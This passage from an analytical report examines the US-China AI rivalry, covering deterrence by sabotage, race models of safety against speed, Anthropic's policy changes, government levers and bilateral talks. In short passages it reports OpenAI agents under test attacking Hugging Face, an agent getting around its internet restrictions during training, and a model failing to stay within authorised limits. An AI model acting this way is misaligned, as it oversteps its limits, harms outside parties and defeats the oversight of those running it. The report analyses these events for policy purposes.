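Another example in the paper shows what an agreement would have to achieve. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of human extinction. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about survival would build it. If inspections cut the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same government would hold back.

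Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference is doubtful, because the same chips can train a model and serve customers, and the most capable models so far have been commercial products.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to attack a bid for dominance, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Their term for this is mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Their argument runs as follows:

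1. A country that rushes to superintelligence endangers every other country, whether it loses control of the system or keeps it.
2. Other countries therefore have reason to stop it, by anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres.
3. Sabotage is fairly easy compared with building and protecting such a project.
4. Because each government knows this, none attempts a grab for dominance.

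They believe this already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments state clearly how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Their strategy is directed against a bid for a monopoly on power and leaves room for competition in chips, the economy and military technology.

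States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. North Korea still built a bomb, however, and none of these cases involved two equal powers using threats to hold each other back.

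The comparison with nuclear weapons has a more basic weakness. Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even though it comes afterwards, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its system. The saboteur must notice the project in time and know which training run warrants sabotage. Both are hard because AI models improve in many small steps, mostly in data centres that also do ordinary business. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the hard, open-ended problems.

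If a government sets its threshold for attacking too low, it may attack a commercial project and start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces most advanced AI chips and is already the most likely cause of a conflict between the two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

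### How a mistaken belief can start the race

In Katzke and Futerman's example, a country that is 50% confident in its rival's restraint should hold back. If a misleading report then lowers its confidence to 5%, it starts a project. When the rival finds out, its own confidence collapses and it starts a project too. Both are now racing although both wanted restraint, and each can cite the other's project as proof that it was right.

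A false alarm of this kind is hard to correct, because the race destroys the evidence that would have exposed it. Missing a real project is also harmful. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China is ahead. That is a sensible argument for watching China closely, but as an argument for starting a project, it would apply whatever the evidence showed.

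The United States has time to check first because it leads in both computing power and model performance. China has less room to wait, so it has more reason to be alarmed by American plans, which its officials can read in English. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner could easily mistake a company leader's essay for government policy, just as some Americans treat Liang's ambitions as Beijing's.

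Graylin and colleagues point out that different definitions of AGI add to the danger. When a Chinese developer promises AGI, it may mean software that can do office work, while an American official may think it plans to build a machine that outthinks everyone.

Governments would do better to watch for the features of a national project than to count mentions of AGI. In China, clear signs would include an order for ByteDance and Alibaba to hand over chips to a single site, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Such limits would be an ambiguous sign, because they could be part of a secret project or an attempt to protect valuable products, as the United States already does with chips.

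## Does the rivalry make AI developers less careful?

Competition gives AI developers a reason to take fewer precautions, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause partly because it feared falling behind. But OpenAI paused some of its training later that year after its systems behaved dangerously. Competition among American companies probably puts at least as much pressure on developers as competition with China does. Competition with China matters more in Washington, where President Trump cites it as a reason not to slow development.

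### A race in which precautions cost speed

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which competitors trade safety against speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early race model that later work builds on. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

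A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The equilibrium is the safety level at which no team can gain by changing its choice alone:

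1. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. With two teams, this is the chance that the rival was ahead by less than ε.
3. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore ε*se*/*m*.
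4. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives:

*s* = *m*/(*ne*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

The paper gives the same formula. With two teams, *m* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, safety is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 1 and reduces the risk to zero. With five teams and full enmity, the risk is 80%. A larger *m* makes the race safer because differences in ability then decide most races, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

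### Does it help to know how close the race is?

In this model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with *m* = 1:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety *s* and a lead of Δ, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. In a close race Δ is small, so the leader takes few precautions.

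If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take large risks because they expect to be behind. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, cannot react to a narrow lead or a weak position, so they all base their decisions on their average prospects.

Later models suggest instead that letting rivals see each other's progress can reduce risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break a mutual slowdown. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites related work in which revealing capabilities also lowers risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

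The game-theory models reach different results because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does. AI developers release new systems every few months and watch one another closely, so the later game-theory models seem more realistic, and the 2013 paper's result is a weak argument for secrecy.

### Do subsidies for computing make developers safer?

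Governments also influence the race by changing what developers pay for computing, and Jensen and colleagues ask what such price changes do to safety. In their model, each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ determines how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety.

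For identical competitors, more expensive compute raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. In an example where α and β are both 0.5, a price rise makes each competitor halve its spending on safety and performance. If θ is 2, the fall in performance makes the system easier to control, and this outweighs the loss of safety research. Safety rises by a factor of 1.41, and a developer that had a 50% chance of avoiding disaster now has a 59% chance. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety research matters more, and the chance falls from 50% to 46%.

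Subsidising one competitor has less predictable effects. A small subsidy can reduce safety, because the recipient may spend most of it on performance and push the rival to cut corners. A very large one makes the recipient so sure of winning that it can be careful without fear of losing, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. That result assumes a prize of fixed size. If a better system also earned more, the developer would still have some reason to hurry.

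Between these extremes, when safety gets much harder with performance, supporting the more productive developer is better than supporting the weaker one, though at the highest values of θ giving no subsidy is best. Supporting the more cautious developer isn't always right either. It reliably helps if the rival believes that safety is far easier than it is, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, so the claims describe patterns in the results and are not mathematically proven.

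The tax write-offs described earlier are worth 2% or 3% of a server's price, so they probably have little effect on safety. Export controls make a bigger difference. If they raise the cost of computing in China by 60%, as the AI Futures Project estimates, American developers pay about 63% of the Chinese price. In the examples in Jensen and colleagues' paper, the subsidised competitor pays 50%. The controls therefore resemble a medium-sized subsidy to the stronger side, which could raise or lower safety depending on θ. There is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so the model can't show whether the controls make AI safer.

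### Where real developers differ from the models

Both models have a single prize, but OpenAI and Anthropic each earn large revenues and release one AI system after another. A company that comes second this year can still do well, which should reduce the temptation to take risks with safety. The temptation would be stronger if the first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a developer can do harm at any stage of the race, whether it is ahead or behind. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were being tested attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The main version of Jensen and colleagues' model fits such cases better because every competitor in it carries its own risk.

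Some safety work helps a developer compete instead of slowing it down. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unsafe, to use Jensen and colleagues' example. But this applies mostly to faults that customers notice. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against a model helping a stranger build a biological weapon.

The competitors in these race models know how their choices affect the risk, but real developers often don't. Anthropic (2026) reports that its AI systems now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are not good enough to show that the risk is high, and by the time a long laboratory study ends, more powerful systems are available. A developer that underestimates the danger will take too few precautions even if it has no rivals, and an outsider could easily mistake this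 for the effect of a race.

Many models reduce the race to two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models only the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest evidence of competitive pressure is a change in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

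Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with narrower promises about delay. They concern models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
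- It has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make such an argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic makes no promise to wait in the case in between, a close race against less careful rivals, which is the dangerous case in the race models. The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

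Anthropic's other stated reasons are that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards were more than one company could manage. Its public explanation doesn't mention China.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the change was smaller than it looked. A footnote in an earlier version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without similar protection. The company also kept all its existing safeguards. But Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting models from theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation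 for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also fault the old policy because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive duties, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break, but they worry that others will use it as an excuse. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's.

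The policy change shows that rivalry can weaken a written commitment. It is weaker evidence about how developers behave, because Anthropic said in February that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others carried on. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still includes an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe is also open to dispute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers. In the model, when one slows down, the others partly follow, and risk falls, though by much less than if one rule applied to all three. Gan warns that the response depends on how the developers expect to share the market, so rivals might not always slow down.

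### Pressure from governments and scarce chips

Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development because he wants to keep the American lead over China. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this expresses high enmity, since it treats a Chinese success as a total loss. His position affects developers indirectly, because a company that would accept a delay if its competitors had to do the same has less hope of a law that binds them all.

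In China, the pressure may come from a shortage of chips. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several people told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave Chinese developers with less computing power for tests, and that developers short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

This is plausible, but the people who made the argument would benefit if the restrictions ended. The same report finds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules rather than as a research priority. If so, they might use most of any extra chips for training. Figures on how much computing Chinese developers used for testing before and after the controls were tightened would be better evidence.

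### Restraint in 2026

The strongest evidence that the rivalry does not make developers less careful comes from OpenAI. In August 2026 it announced that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

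A company that cared only about staying ahead would hardly have paused. But the pauses came after the danger had become obvious, and OpenAI itself decided when they would start and end. They suggest that developers will accept a delay after seeing their own systems misbehave, but are poor evidence that developers will wait while the danger is still hypothetical, as Anthropic had promised to do in its original policy.

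Company leaders also began to call for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two things had changed his mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable system might do. He proposes three steps:

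1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with other countries, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation and a list of Anthropic's voluntary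 steps.

Statements like these are easy to make, and critics suspect a commercial motive. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list on the stock market when Amodei called for restraint. Others warn that rules written now would protect the established companies. But a company can benefit from a slowdown and still be right about the danger, and outside evaluators would at least make broken promises easier to detect.

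Fudenberg and Koh show when profit-seeking firms might hold back without any law. In their model, research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Once either firm goes above that level, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. For two firms level with each other at the edge of safety, keeping pace with safety research pays both of them more than racing forever if:

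yearly risk of disaster > (1 − *g*) × yearly profit growth from racing

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the risk has to be above 5% a year.

Even then, each firm may be tempted to overtake the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the outcomes they compare, only racing is stable when the risk is low and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either is possible, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If developers are in that middle range, public support from Altman and Musk could do some good by changing those expectations.

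### Published safety practice in the two countries

Leading American developers appear to publish more about catastrophic risks than Chinese ones do. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish such documents.

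American developers still largely assess their own work. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, with outside review required only in a few cases. A published framework doesn't guarantee careful conduct, since OpenAI had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Chinese regulators have concentrated on whether AI-generated content follows state rules and avoids sensitive political topics. Graylin found that developers regard these rules as a burden and largely do not prioritise the risk of losing control of an AI system. His co-author Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed by the growing network of Chinese safety institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks, and studies how to interpret and control models. The Beijing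 Institute of AI Safety and Governance has developed tests that cover catastrophic risks.

The two accounts are compatible because Graylin describes companies and Triolo mainly describes research institutes. The institutes have limited power over the companies. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

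Both accounts rest largely on conversations and presentations at one event, so they are a rough guide to what developers do internally. We also cannot attribute the difference between the countries to their rivalry. Chinese developers may pay little attention to loss of control because their regulators ask about other things.

### Rivals at home and abroad

American developers would be under pressure even if China had no AI industry. Karpf describes the present situation as a race among a few technology companies for market share and investors' money, and Amodei himself blames "commercial incentives" for a possible race to the bottom. Gan's model has no foreign rival, but its three developers still rush from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months.

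Gan assumes that safety research continues throughout, and that a year of it cuts the danger from later systems by about 64%. Under these assumptions, racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and the common limit lowers it to about 4%. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing on safety, instead of 5%, would lower the risk from racing only to about 54%. These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and from Gan's assumptions.

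Competition for the commercial prize accounts for 65% of the difference between 75% and 4%, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The rest arises because each developer ignores most of the harm it could do to the others. If racing carries a 25% risk, competition's share is 44%. These shares partly reflect how Gan built the model, because he set the strength of competition at whatever level would make developers race at the assumed speed. If real developers race because they think the risk is small, the model overstates competition's share.

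The formula for a race with public capabilities, *s* = Δ/*e*, gives a way to compare domestic and foreign rivals. Suppose an American leader is 0.1 ahead of another American company, whose enmity is 0.5, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese developer, whose enmity is 1. To stop the American rival from overtaking, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, while the Chinese rival would allow 0.4/1 = 0.4. The leader would therefore still choose 0.2 if the Chinese developer disappeared, but could raise its safety level to 0.4 if the American rival did.

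The numbers are invented, but the order of the gaps is realistic. Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the best Chinese models are about half a year behind. Each company's most urgent competitor is therefore probably the other. A Chinese rival would matter more if the gap closed.

Foreign rivalry has a stronger effect on the possible remedies. A common limit could restrain American developers without putting any of them at a disadvantage at home, but it would let Chinese developers catch up. Gan finds that developers would also slow down if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. Those discoveries would reach China too, so an American government that wants to keep its lead is unlikely to encourage publication.

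### How much time does a lead buy?

The Institute for Progress put the American lead at about 6.5 months in autumn 2026. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would be gone after 13 months. The Americans would make 6.5 months' worth of progress in that time, which would give them 6.5 extra months for safety work. A complete stop would gain the same amount of time but use up the lead in 6.5 months.

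Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but that is roughly two to four times the present American lead. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would probably progress more slowly if American developers did. Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wants to protect the lead through chip controls, better security against theft and measures against distillation.

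These measures could also make Chinese cooperation less likely. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. If Chinese developers are right that scarce chips reduce their testing, the controls would give American developers more time to be careful, partly at the expense of testing in China.

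A lead helps safety only if developers use the extra time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use current AI systems to study safety, so if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to learn from each generation. A country that uses its lead to move further ahead therefore loses some of the time the lead was supposed to provide.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium if they expect losing control of AI to be harmful enough. Their choice also depends on the size of the gap between them.

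A national lead also doesn't mean any one company has time to wait. Anthropic's promise to delay applies when no competitor, American or Chinese, is close. The United States was ahead of China throughout 2026, yet Anthropic decided in February that it could not promise to pause alone. American developers would have to slow down together to use the lead for safety, and Amodei says some forms of such coordination are legally difficult without government support.

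## What can the two governments control, alone and together?

Neither government appears to inspect frontier training runs routinely. China can keep a model off its domestic market, and the United States can withhold government business or deny chips to foreign buyers. But both learn about training mainly from what companies tell them. Together they have agreed to discuss AI risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed to any limit on training.

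A government can influence a developer by owning shares in it, by supplying it with computing power or contracts, or by making rules.

| Means | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Minority stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu | 9.9% of Intel, none known in the leading model developers |
| Computing and contracts | Vouchers, state data centres, access to telecoms customers | Defence contracts, laboratory computing, federal land |
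| Rules | Registration before a public launch | State disclosure laws, export controls, voluntary federal testing |

### What Chinese shareholders and regulators can do

*China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that the commissions managing China's state holdings influence companies as shareholders, not as regulators. Their power therefore depends largely on votes. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes to approve a merger or change the company's charter, and a tenth to call an extra shareholders' meeting. State investors in DeepSeek are far from either threshold, because most of them hold their stakes through partnerships that the founder manages.

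But a small stake can carry special rights. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed entity had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. No such right is publicly known at DeepSeek. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

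Registration gives the state much more control. Since August 2023, a developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to go through roughly these steps:

1. It tests the model against a national standard, using at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
2. It submits the results to the internet regulator, with information about the training data.
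3. The regulator checks the model and either registers it or asks for changes.
4. The developer can then launch the service.

These rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, so they don't restrict training. The tests mostly concern banned content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass them and still be good at breaking into computers.

Several institutes could test for such dangers. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of these institutes, appeared around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Graylin's co-author Triolo sees them dividing the work, with Shanghai AI Laboratory building the testing tools while Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work out which risks matter. As far as is publicly known, none of the institutes can require a company to hand over an unreleased model.

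#### Possible limits on exporting models

In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's strongest models, which might also cover models not yet released. Officials had discussed the idea with large technology companies. Yet the heads of Chinese developers told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models. He suggests the developers may not know of the plan yet, officials may disagree about it, or the limit may be narrower than a ban on open weights. His co-author Kristy Loke thinks a blanket ban is unlikely because President Xi Jinping made openness the centre of his AI strategy in a speech that July.

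China's government could order a company to block foreign customers from an online service. An open-weight model is harder to control because nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it, so officials would have to learn about the model and measure its abilities before its release. An export limit might therefore push China to set up compulsory testing before release, even if the limit were meant only to protect valuable technology.

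### American testing, promises and state laws

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body that tests frontier models. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, so CAISI's reliance on voluntary agreements matters most for American companies' closed models.

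In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with the results of safety tests. Such a run costs about $100 million to $210 million in rented computing at the prices and utilisation used earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so nobody can sue or fine a company for ignoring it. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise that company. Still, once an auditor has reported a fault, directors can't easily claim that they didn't know about it.

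On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported. The force will have to rely on companies' consent or on powers that other agencies already hold, such as export licensing, unless Congress gives it powers of its own.

Some states have binding rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest developers must publish their safety plans. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law requires state approval for a training run. The federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws may try to overturn both.

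### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A contract dispute shows how much pressure the US government can apply as a customer. After Anthropic signed its contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, the department wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that he issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March 2026. The government normally uses this label for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

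Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts:

- In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the designation under a military procurement law was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.
- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act by two votes to one.

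Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The court held that FASCSA covers such risks even when the supplier has no hostile intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model through updates. Nearly every software supplier can do that, so the ruling could affect many other companies.

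The appeals ruling was still in force on 20 November. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive. Meanwhile, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in defence work and remove it if the department tells them to.

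Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, argued that the department can't depend on a supplier that forbids uses such as weapons development. He has a point. Soldiers could die if software rejected a command during an operation, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations to carry out. But the department could have bought from another supplier without also restricting Anthropic's business with contractors. In a court filing, 17 former national security officials warned that the designation would discourage developers from building in safeguards.

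### When does a government's own interest weaken its rules?

A government has a reason to go easy on a company when a fine or delay would reduce its own income. The National AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is too small to matter much to Beijing, but a city that has invested in a local developer has more to lose. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Closing the developer would hurt them on at least the first three.

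The United States has a similar conflict in its chip exports, because it earns money from licensed H200 sales to China. It still tightened the rules on remote access in November, so this income has not determined its policy.

A government can also depend on developers without owning them. Jernite and colleagues calculate that in June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a group of large technology companies with major AI businesses were together worth about 38% of the value of American listed shares. The figure for a comparable Chinese group was about 23%. Rules that lower these companies' share prices also reduce voters' savings. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying after his November visit to China that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

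A government is likely to be lenient with a supplier it cannot replace. The American military reportedly used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic collapsed. But it also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could punish one developer and still buy from the others. Its interest as a buyer led it to push for fewer restrictions on the model.

These conflicts of interest do the least harm when the body that judges safety doesn't buy from developers, compete with them or gain from their growth. Neither country fully meets this standard. CAISI belongs to a department that also promotes AI exports, and Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models.

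### From Beijing to Shenzhen

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally established a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The next round of the dialogue is due in November.

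ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Each government has therefore publicly committed to the same two things. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

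In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology, according to the summary of his prepared remarks in HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Sharing test methods is a realistic start because neither side has to show the other its models.

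Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate session.

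Bessent announced the most specific result, saying on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" actions, which is a much narrower promise. Xi's published remark about human control doesn't mention the military. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their official accounts.

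Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. At the same summit he rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. He may accept arrangements with China alone, but China wants the United Nations to have the central role.

### What the incident channel still lacks

VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several experts how the channel could work. Their answers show how much the governments still have to settle:

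| Open question | Suggestions |
|---|---|
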